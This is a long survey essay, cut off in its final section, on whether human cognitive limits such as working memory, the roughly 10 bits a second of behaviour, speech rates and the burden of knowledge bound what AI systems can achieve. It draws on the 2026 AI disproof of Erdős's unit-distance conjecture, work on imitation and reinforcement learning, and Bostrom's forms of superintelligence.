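# Whether human cognitive limits bound what artificial minds could achieve

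## What it would mean for human limits to bound machines

A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, thinks slowly, dies, and passes on knowledge mostly through talk and text. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on hardware free of most of these limits, but people build the systems, and language models, the best-known kind, learn first from text that people wrote. Do the makers' limits carry over to the machines? In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization", so the answer matters. A machine that escaped this limit could change the pace of invention, while one that inherited it would mostly do familiar things faster.

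A result from May 2026 makes the question concrete. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid whose neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four partners, which makes about $2n$ pairs. If the grid is shrunk until five steps equal one unit, each point far enough from the edge has twelve partners, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$ adds eight in slanting directions to the four along the grid lines. That makes about $6n$ pairs. Better choices of distance in larger grids raise the count to roughly $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ for a positive constant $c$, with an exponent that stays above 1 but approaches it as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$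 grows.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. A group of mathematicians then simplified and checked the argument. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a later paper on automated mathematics, states that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, infinitely many point sets have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit-distance pairs. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems and was one of nine mathematicians to verify the result, said in The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem* that he, like most people, had expected a proof of the conjecture. Seven months earlier he had dismissed an OpenAI executive's claim about ten other Erdős problems because the model had only found solutions already in the literature, whereas this disproof was new.

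Even so, people were heavily involved. Erdős posed the problem, earlier mathematicians had developed the number theory that the model drew on, and human experts judged the proof correct.

### Four routes by which human limits could bind

Human limits could bound machines most obviously through training data, which contain only what people knew. Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, and that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability in many important fields. In their thought experiment, an agent trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on that of three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms. Getting past each way of thinking took experiments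 on the world, which more of the same text would not have supplied.

How tight this limit is depends on what "contain" means. A library contains the sentences in it and, in a looser sense, everything that follows from them. When GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, apparently solved another Erdős problem in about 80 minutes, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the anatomy of integers and the theory of Markov processes (chains of random steps). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* concludes that new knowledge can lie hidden in known material. So the claim that a model cannot go beyond the sentences in its data is false, at least in mathematics. It is much harder to test whether a model can go beyond what is reachable from all those sentences together, and nobody knows how much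 that includes.

Human limits could also bound machines through human judgement. If people score a system's output, and training pushes the system towards high scores, then it gets no reward for an idea whose value the judges fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" and propose to replace the judges' opinions with measured consequences, such as the resting heart rate of a person following a health plan or the tensile strength of a new material. The ceiling is lower in fields where output is harder to judge. People can often check a proof that they could not have found, but, as Bloom told The Indian Express, they can argue about whether a piece of creative writing is any good.

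Human limits could also bound machines through the choice of problems, since a machine may be able to solve a problem that nobody thinks to give it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have answered questions Erdős posed in the middle of the twentieth century. Something like this limit seems to have affected work on the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős and Endre Szemerédi made famous. Four mathematicians, inspired by the unit-distance counterexample, disproved it over the real numbers. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that a public model released before their proof could have done it alone. If that is right, the obstacle was how people used the model rather than its ability.

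Finally, the limit might apply to every possible mind. Some statements have no proof in a given system, some calculations need more steps than any physical computer could take, and some facts can be learned only from experiments that run for years. Such barriers would stop machines for the same reason they stop people, and better data or better judges would not help. Philosophers also discuss cognitive closure, the condition of a mind that cannot form the concepts needed to understand a certain truth. A machine might escape closure if it results from the particular structure of the human brain, but not if every finite mind is subject to it.

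### What a model gets from text

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the values to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training by reward.

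Language models are useful because they generalise, which means they perform well on cases that differ from those they were trained on. A lookup table of old passages could not handle a new sentence. A model that correctly completes "4,817 + 2,356 =" has generalised if that sum appears nowhere in its training data. Generalisation comes in degrees, and finding a new idea requires much more of it than adding unfamiliar numbers.

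The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match those of the text, mistakes included. Even so, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on transcripts of chess games sometimes played better than every player in the data. The result depends on how moves are drawn from the model. Sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities reproduces the players' blunders. Sampling at low temperature, which favours the most probable move, works like a vote in which the blunders are outvoted because different players blunder in different ways.

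In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three ways in which a model that imitates experts can outperform all of them. They invented a set of facts about fictional entities and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. The first way resembles voting. Each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, but a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, because experts who knew a fact agreed on it while the errors were scattered. When answers were instead sampled in proportion to their probabilities, the model did about as well as a single expert. Voting fails when experts share the same misconceptions, but a model can still outperform each of them in a second way if they write more about what they know well, as lawyers do about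 law. The third way is to combine facts from different sources. If one source gives the name of a woman's employer and another gives the city where that employer has its office, the model can name the city where she works, which neither source could do alone.

All of this needs sources that differ from one another. Pooling them cannot correct an error that everybody makes or supply a fact that nobody recorded. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that a model that predicts people, rather than copying particular ones, might produce the writing of a person who does not exist yet, such as a better mathematician in some imagined future. The paper concedes that even this approach could not draw out abilities beyond those of any conceivable human, though that limit is distant and rather vague.

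### What trial and checking add

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions and adjusting it towards those that earn reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers turn people's preferences into a reward model and train the language model to score highly on it. This makes the training directly subject to the limits of human judgement. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check the results instead. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result, such as a program's tests, a laboratory assay, a human judge, or a proof checker like Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof.

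A common recipe runs as follows. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. No person has to have written the winning solution, or even to have thought of it.

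This is why imitation and search could have different ceilings. An imitator depends on what its sources wrote and what can be built from it, while a searcher depends on what its verifier can recognise and what its attempts can reach. In principle, a program that printed every possible string of symbols and passed each one to Lean would eventually find a proof of every theorem that Lean's rules can prove, but it would take far too long to prove anything interesting. Practical systems need a way to choose what to try, and so far they have mostly taken it from people. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, began with around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and then, by Silver and Sutton's account, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. In board games, self-play (reinforcement learning against versions of the same system) has relied even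 less on human examples.

The formula also shows that search stalls when all eight attempts at a problem fail, because every reward then equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that models therefore tend to learn nothing from the hardest problems, even though they have the most to learn from them. In their tests on competition mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems that models solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, though it can considerably improve the first attempt. They then gave each model a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, before further reinforcement learning. This raised the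 share to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The range of problems a model can solve can therefore expand, but in these tests the expansion came from outside help.

Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning creates ability or mainly brings out what the base model already had. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model with its reinforcement-trained version on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then let the base model write, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

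The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that the ability was there all along. Each borrowed token changes everything written after it, and much of mathematical skill may consist of knowing which choice to make at the few points that matter. The experiment also used a model with about four billion parameters, and training at a far greater scale may have different effects.

### Speed, number and quality

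A machine could exceed human limits in quite different ways. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. For example, a copy of a good engineer's mind running a thousand times faster would finish ten years of work in under four days. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as a million copies of that engineer, each testing a different component of an aircraft. It does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual illustration is that a chimpanzee could not follow a proof in algebra even with more time or the help of other chimpanzees.

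A machine that can do what a competent researcher does, but faster, has the first form. There is plenty of room for such a speed-up, since the guide reports Bostrom's figure that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons. If the machine's owners can also copy it freely, and the copies can share a large and reliable memory, the second form follows too, provided somebody solves the problem of organising them. Neither step shows whether a machine could have the third form, because a result that a person could have reached with more time, or a team with more members, is no sign of a new kind of mind. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) was sceptical even of the first step. He argued that it is hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence, and that good indexing and retrieval from memory matter more for recognising patterns.

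Some people doubt that the third form, quality, is separate from speed. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can, one step at a time, so perhaps a better mind is only a faster one. But a person can execute a program's steps without understanding what the program has found, and a calculation that takes a million lifetimes is out of reach in practice. Bostrom also allows that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a fast enough mind might design a better one. This makes the distinction less important in the long run, but it leaves open whether a qualitatively better mind is possible.

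The unit-distance disproof fits the first two forms more easily than the third. Bloom attributes such results to modern mathematicians having more depth than breadth, so a technique from one field may apply in another without anybody noticing. Breadth is a matter of memory, and a well-chosen committee has it. Nine people could follow the finished argument, and other mathematicians soon built on it.

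### Today's systems and any possible machine

Claims about what AI systems do now need different evidence from claims about what any machine could ever do, but people often confuse the two. Silver and Sutton's doubts about imitation concern one method of training. Even if they are right, machines that learn in other ways might not have the same limits.

The best evidence of what today's systems can do comes from controlled tests, backed by the record of their discoveries. The record alone can mislead. Tao has complained that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, costs and human help. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, responded with a fixed set of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, each to be settled in Lean without human guidance and with at most 300 dollars of computing. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved 3% of them, and four other systems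 solved none. These results apply only to the models tested, at that budget. The software around a model also affects what it can do. *Stellar Colosseum* reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, arrived at the central structure of the unit-distance argument without internet access, after fifteen rounds in which software carried forward its partial results and failed attempts.

One confirmed success refutes the claim that a given kind of machine can never do a task, but even a hundred failures leave open what a later machine might do. Only an argument that covers all machines can establish a permanent limit. Such arguments come from mathematics or philosophy and are only as good as their premises, and a theorem about unlimited time or arbitrary data may have little bearing on a working laboratory. Measurements of people establish only the level that a machine would have to exceed.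 Experiments that remove human examples or change the judge can show which of the four routes limits a given system. Trends and forecasts are used to predict what later machines will do, on the assumption that whatever has driven progress so far will continue to do so.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), W. T. Gowers asked whether anyone can still name a mathematical capability that people have and AI lacks, and how one would show that AI lacks it. He suggested comparing the complexity of the proofs each can find. That would measure the gap at a given date, but no score on a set of problems can settle whether a gap has to remain.

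## Measured limits of human memory, speed and teaching, beside those of machines

Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how much people hold in mind, how fast they act and how fast they talk. Economists and anthropologists have studied what happens to knowledge when there is too much for one person to hold. Each measurement depends on what the researcher chose to count, and a comparison with machines is fair only if similar things are counted for both.

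### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds the few things a person is actively thinking about, such as the digit to carry in an addition. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat a list of about seven items. Cowan (2000) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the underlying capacity is only about four chunks. A chunk is a group of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with anything else in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" make twelve items, but anyone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

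To find the limit, an experimenter has to stop people from forming new chunks, either by presenting more at once than anyone can rehearse or by making people repeat a single word aloud while they study the list. Chen and Cowan (2009) taught people arbitrary pairs of words, such as "desk" and "ball", and then blocked rehearsal by having them repeat a word aloud. People remembered about three units whether the units were single words or learned pairs, so learning had doubled what a chunk could contain without changing the number of chunks. Saults and Cowan (2007) showed people coloured squares while loudspeakers played digits. People remembered about four squares when they attended only to the squares, and about four items in total when they attended to both. This suggests that a single store serves both sight and hearing.

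Other results fit a single number less well. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people recalled about eight digits or nearly six concrete words, and others that put the span at four to five colours but only one to two shaded cubes. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) proposed that people lose track of how items fit together before they lose the items. His participants learned word lists of different lengths and then had to identify a particular word. With longer lists, they increasingly chose another word from the same list but rarely chose one that had not been on it. In *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, Cowan (2022) reanalysed the experiment that reused the same few words and found a limit on the words as well. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers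 increasingly agree that attention limits the store, but have not agreed on how to define or measure the limit.

The four-chunk limit on working memory is a poor measure of how complicated a thought can be, because a mathematician can treat a whole theorem as one chunk after years of practice. The limit matters most when someone has to relate several unfamiliar things, which is common in research. A written page can hold many more items, but the reader still has to bring them back to mind a few at a time.

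### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated the speed of human behaviour by asking how many different things a person could have done in a given time. They measured the answer in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. If $p(a_i)$ is the probability of action $a_i$, the uncertainty about what somebody will do in the next second is

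$$H(A) = -\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i).$$

Part of that uncertainty is noise unrelated to the task. Subtracting this noise gives the information rate, $I = H(A) - H(A|C)$, where $C$ is the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term is zero when the person performs the task without error.

An advanced typist copying English types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the calculation counts only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key the typist presses, and not how hard they press it or whether they blink between keystrokes.

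Slow fingers cannot be the whole explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of study, which gives 65 / 5.5, or nearly 12 bits a second of perception. The authors' survey of other activities gives these rates:

| Activity | Bits a second |
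|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Fast, accurate arm movements in a laboratory | 10–12 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest rate is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits a second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is precise enough for Zheng and Meister's comparison with the senses. The light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Behaviour uses roughly one part in a hundred million of what the senses take in.

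"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" considers whether the brain absorbs much more than behaviour reveals, and argues against this using experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The animals saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even a kitten that learned the new range perfectly gained only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. But this calculation covers a single statistic of the visual world, and leaves out what a child takes in while learning to recognise faces or predict how objects fall. The paper also concedes that some unconscious route into memory is possible, though its authors know of no convincing proposal. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore much better supported for deliberate tasks than for everything a brain learns.

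People also think about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. At a party, people can follow any one conversation but not all of them at once. Machines do not have this limit. In contests between people and programs in the video game StarCraft, the organisers slow the programs to a human rate of action.

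### Why a larger or faster brain is hard to build

Evolution could in principle have given people more neurons or faster ones, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the drawbacks of each. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of the energy a resting person consumes. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry the signals, conduct faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%.

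Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but they would be less reliable. A neuron fires when tiny valves in its membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through. Heat makes the channels open at random, and a neuron needs many of them so that these random openings average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six times a second by accident, and slightly thinner ones would fire by accident more than 100 times a second.

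Laughlin expects diminishing returns from bigger brains rather than an absolute barrier, and primates show that evolution can sometimes avoid those diminishing returns. Primate neurons stay small as brains grow, so a 1.4-kilogram human brain can hold about 100 billion of them. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh about 45 kilograms.

These physical constraints do not explain why behaviour is so slow. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. They also cite a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions. Hundreds of these circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They tentatively suggest that the first nervous systems steered an animal through one place at a time, and that thought inherited this arrangement. If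 they are right, more neurons alone would not make people think faster. A machine organised differently could avoid the restriction, even if its parts were no better than neurons.

Computer chips face the same trade-off among information, energy and noise, since very small transistors also become unreliable. But engineers can start again with a new technology, while evolution has to modify the parts that animals already have.

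### The speed of speech

People cannot copy a memory from one brain to another, so most of what they learn from others comes through language. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. Each text had a similar meaning in every language. The team measured how many syllables the speakers produced per second. They then used separate collections of written text to calculate how much information a syllable carries in each language, given the syllable before it in the word.

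People spoke faster in languages whose syllables carried less information. The average syllable carried from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 bits in Vietnamese. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from CNRS, the French national research organisation, explains that 5 bits correspond to a choice among 32 syllables and 8 bits to a choice among 256. To convey 39 bits a second, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each but fewer than five at 8 bits each. The measured information rate averaged 39.15 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5.10, and varied less between languages than the syllable rate did.

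That figure overestimates what listeners learn, because the calculation took account of neighbouring syllables within a word but ignored the rest of the sentence, which makes many words easy to guess. Zheng and Meister therefore argue that the true rate is lower, and estimate it at 13 bits a second for a listener following a talk in English. Coupé and colleagues also had their speakers read at a comfortable pace, so they measured a normal rate rather than a maximum. They suggest that languages settle in this range because denser speech at high speed would strain both speaker and listener.

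### The growing cost of reaching the edge of a field

Slow learning matters more when there is more to learn. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, observes that a person must learn everything from well under a million hours of experience. The amount written about most subjects keeps growing, so researchers must learn more before they reach the edge of a field. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In patent records, he found that compared with inventors of earlier decades, later inventors were older when they made their first invention, worked in larger teams and specialised more narrowly. All three trends would be expected if each new generation had more to learn and no more time to learn it.

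The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied the output of research instead. They defined research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the thing being improved}}{\text{number of researchers}},$$

where the number of researchers is adjusted for their cost. If 100 researchers used to improve a product by 4% a year and it now takes 400 to achieve the same 4%, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Bloom and colleagues found falls of this kind in computer chips, farming and medicine, and in the economy as a whole.

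Research productivity could be falling because human minds are limited or because the remaining problems are harder. A machine that has read the whole literature should escape much of the burden of knowledge, but it will still find the remaining problems hard if earlier researchers have already solved the easy ones. The productivity figures cannot separate these explanations, because both predict that the same progress will require more researchers. Jones's data on age and specialisation point more directly to the burden of knowledge, but they are also ambiguous, since harder problems might require longer training and bigger teams too. Changes in how institutions fund and reward research could also contribute.

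Some of the difficulty of making computer chips comes from physics and would face any designer, human or machine. Scientific American warned that in transistors of about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of a single boron atom would make behaviour unpredictable. The recent results on Erdős's problems suggest that human minds limited progress there, at least if the mathematician Thomas Bloom is right that his colleagues lack breadth. The extent to which human limits hold back progress therefore probably differs from field to field, and reading speed will help least where progress depends on slow experiments.

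### How groups keep and lose knowledge

Specialists overcome some of these limits by dividing up what there is to know. Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one person could invent alone, and it depends on people copying one another well enough to keep it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how a population could lose a skill. In his model each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of $N$. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners happen to do better. The average skill $\bar z$ then changes in each generation by

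$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\gamma + \ln N),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much learners typically lose in copying, $\beta$ measures how much their results vary, and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement, which the next generation can then copy.

Suppose $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$. The average skill level then holds steady in a group of about 83 people ($N = e^{5-\gamma}$). In a group of 40 it falls by about $0.7\beta$ each generation, and in a group of 400 it rises by about $1.6\beta$. For a harder skill, with $\alpha$ seven times $\beta$, the threshold is about 616 people. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania apparently lost complex tools after rising seas separated the island from mainland Australia.

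In a laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, participants played a computer game in which they could make a simple tool (an arrowhead) or a complex one (a fishing net) and learn from other members of their group. Larger groups were better at preserving the complex design and at improving both designs. Other experiments have found no advantage for larger groups, and critics of Henrich's account dispute both the archaeological evidence from Tasmania and the assumption that learners can identify and copy the best person. Surveys of real societies also give conflicting results, partly because a count of people in one place ignores their contacts with neighbours. The laboratory results show that group size can matter when people learn in a particular way, but not that it caused the losses in Tasmania.

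The formula can also be applied to machines. A perfect copy loses nothing, so $\alpha$ is zero and even a single computer can preserve a skill. But if every copy is identical and does the same thing, $\beta$ is also zero, and a million copies discover no more than one. For more copies to discover more, they have to try different things. Griffiths makes a related comparison between human populations and the particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a set of hypotheses, weights each by how well it explains new data, and draws the next set in proportion to the weights. In his analogy, each person holds one hypothesis, and the next generation tends to learn from the people whose hypotheses worked. If all the hypotheses are the same at the start, weighting them cannot favor better ones. Model collapse, the loss of rare and varied content when models are trained repeatedly on model output, is one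 way a population of machines could end up with the same hypotheses.

### Copying a trained model

Some arithmetic shows how differently people and machines pass on what they have learned. Suppose that a person takes in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 50 years. The total is

$$10 \times 50 \times 365.25 \times 16 \times 3600 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits},$$

or about 1.3 gigabytes. A file containing the adjustable values of a trained language model might take up 26.6 gigabytes, which is $2.13 \times 10^{11}$ bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second transfers it in 213 seconds, less than four minutes. At 39 bits a second, a person would need about 170 years without a pause to read out the same number of bits.

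The receiving computer can then do whatever the first one could. A newly qualified doctor can pass on her training only by teaching it over several years. This advantage of machines does not depend on whether the figure of 10 bits a second is exactly right.

The 1.3 gigabytes estimate what a person takes in, while the 26.6 gigabytes measure the space a model occupies, so the two figures don't show that the model knows twenty times as much as the person. Zheng and Meister estimate that describing every connection in a human brain would take about 50 terabytes of space, nearly 2,000 times the size of the model file. They regard that as a vast overestimate of what a brain needs to store, and a model's file may also be much larger than the knowledge in it.

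Throughput is also different from understanding. It takes one bit of information to say whether Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is true, and mathematicians went without that bit for 80 years. Someone could have guessed it correctly in a second without understanding anything. The value of an idea depends on what follows from it and how hard it was to find, and a count of bits measures neither.

Copying makes it easier to do a large job quickly. AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days. The job involved 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day. If a line averages 30 characters, a typist working at ten characters a second for 16 hours a day would need about four weeks just to type it. A port is close to an ideal task for many agents at once, because it divides into parts and the existing program shows what the new one has to do. The port is good evidence of speed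 and parallel work, but much weaker evidence about whether the agents could have designed Bun in the first place, and the number of lines doesn't measure the quality of the result.

### Limits that machines have instead

A language model has a kind of working memory called its context, which is the text it can take into account when it predicts the next token. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so $n$ tokens require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. Other designs reduce the computation by comparing fewer pairs or compressing older text, but they may lose details. A context can still be far longer than any list a person could repeat, but tokens are not equivalent to chunks in human memory. The model may also fail to use a fact in its context or to relate it correctly to another fact 50 pages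 away.

A model's adjustable values normally stay fixed after its developers release it. A user can explain something new, and the model can use it for the rest of the conversation, but the explanation does not change the model. People who build software around models compensate by saving notes and feeding them back in later. The fifteen rounds in which Gemini 3.1 Pro approached the unit-distance argument depended on that kind of record. Notes can carry forward a fact or a failed attempt, but they are less suited to a skill, just as reading how to ride a bicycle is a poor substitute for practice.

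Developers could keep training a model after its release, but new training can damage old abilities. This can happen even in a model with only two adjustable values, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The model receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose it first learns to return 2 when both inputs are 1, using $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. It then trains on a new case, where it should return 3 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Because $x_2$ is zero, only $w_1$ affects the result, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The model now gets the new case right, but it returns 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1.

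The model could have fit both cases, since $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ gives the right answer each time, and training on the two together would have found those values. This is why developers often mix old material into new training. Doing so protects earlier learning, but they have to keep the old material and pay to process it again. They can also save a copy of the earlier model so that nothing it learned has to be lost permanently, whereas a person who has forgotten a language has no earlier copy to restore.

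The same example shows that merging what two separately trained copies of a model have learned is harder than duplicating one of them. Suppose one copy keeps the values (1, 1), which suit the old case, and another has moved to (3, 1), which suits the new one. Their average, (2, 1), gives 3 instead of 2 for the old case and 2 instead of 3 for the new one. Griffiths is right that a single system can learn from experiences many machines gather in parallel, but this works best if the machines share their data or synchronize their values during training.

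### Whether the limits produced the abilities

Griffiths argues that three limits shaped human intelligence: people have little time to learn, a fixed amount of brain to think with, and no direct way to share its contents. Limited time favoured rapid learning, because people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing that many. Limited computation favoured breaking problems into parts, and limited communication favoured language, teaching and cumulative culture. A machine without these limits may never acquire the abilities that people developed to cope with them, so it may not be able to do everything people do.

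His example of the Rubik's cube shows the difference. Computer scientists have proved that no arrangement needs more than 20 moves, and a machine can find the shortest solution in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but their method has intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and fits in a short booklet. A person can learn the method, explain it and perhaps adapt it to another puzzle.

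Some psychologists have suggested that a small working memory has advantages. In some mathematical models, searching through information is most efficient when the information is in groups of about 3.5 items. A small memory might also help children learn grammar, because they would forget many of the exceptions and keep the general rule. Others think the limit is simply the most that the brain's resources can support. Nobody has shown that people with larger working memories are worse at learning general rules, and they tend to score higher on intelligence tests.

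Griffiths's argument explains why human abilities are useful to people, but human limits alone cannot have produced them. As he acknowledges, all vertebrates have short lives, fixed brains and no means of copying memories, yet other vertebrates did not develop algebra or scientific journals. Something else must have contributed, and a machine might acquire it without sharing the limits. A language model also learns from text full of explanations, plans and intermediate goals, so it could pick up these habits from people who needed them, even if it never needed them.

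Some of the limits also return when a problem is hard enough. Griffiths writes that with sufficient computation there is no need for intermediate goals, because a machine can plan all the way to the end. That is true of the Rubik's cube, but a machine looking for a difficult proof still has to divide up the problem and choose what to try. He describes this choice with a formula: pick the computation $c$ that maximises

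$$\max_a E_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c),$$

where $E_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)]$ is the value that the machine expects from action $a$ after doing the computation. Faster hardware lowers the cost of each step but does not make it zero.

Developers can also impose a limit on purpose. In metalearning, they train a system on many tasks but give it only a little data for each. The system starts every task from the same values. Training adjusts these starting values so that a little further training works well across all the tasks. Griffiths compares adjusting the starting values to evolution, and the brief training on each task to a single life. The method is meant to make the system learn quickly, but this ability comes from a data limit the developers chose and applies only to tasks that resemble those it practised.

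A machine's capacity for discovery is best tested where data are scarce and nobody can supply more. Griffiths calculated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on as many words as a person could speak in more than 5,000 years of continuous talk. Training on that scale works for language because people have already written so much. But he names particle physics and cosmology among the sciences with very limited data, and any field is short of examples where its questions are new. There a machine, like a person, has to learn from few examples, and its ability to do so matters more than how fast it can read or copy.

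## Philosophical arguments about which ideas a mind can reach

A small working memory or a slow reading speed makes an idea take longer to understand, but doesn't make it impossible to understand. Some philosophers argue that a given kind of mind can never understand certain truths, however much time and paper it has. Others argue that any mind able to explain things at all can in principle explain everything. If people can only understand a fixed range of ideas, a machine with a different design might understand ideas outside that range. If there is no such limit, people could in principle understand anything a machine could.

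### Cognitive closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which lie outside human abilities. He bases this on an analogy with language learning. Children learn their first language quickly from limited examples because, he argues, they start with built-in expectations about how languages work. The same expectations would make a language with a very different structure hard or impossible for them to learn. If people also have an inborn capacity for forming scientific theories, it should make some theories easy to find and put others out of reach.

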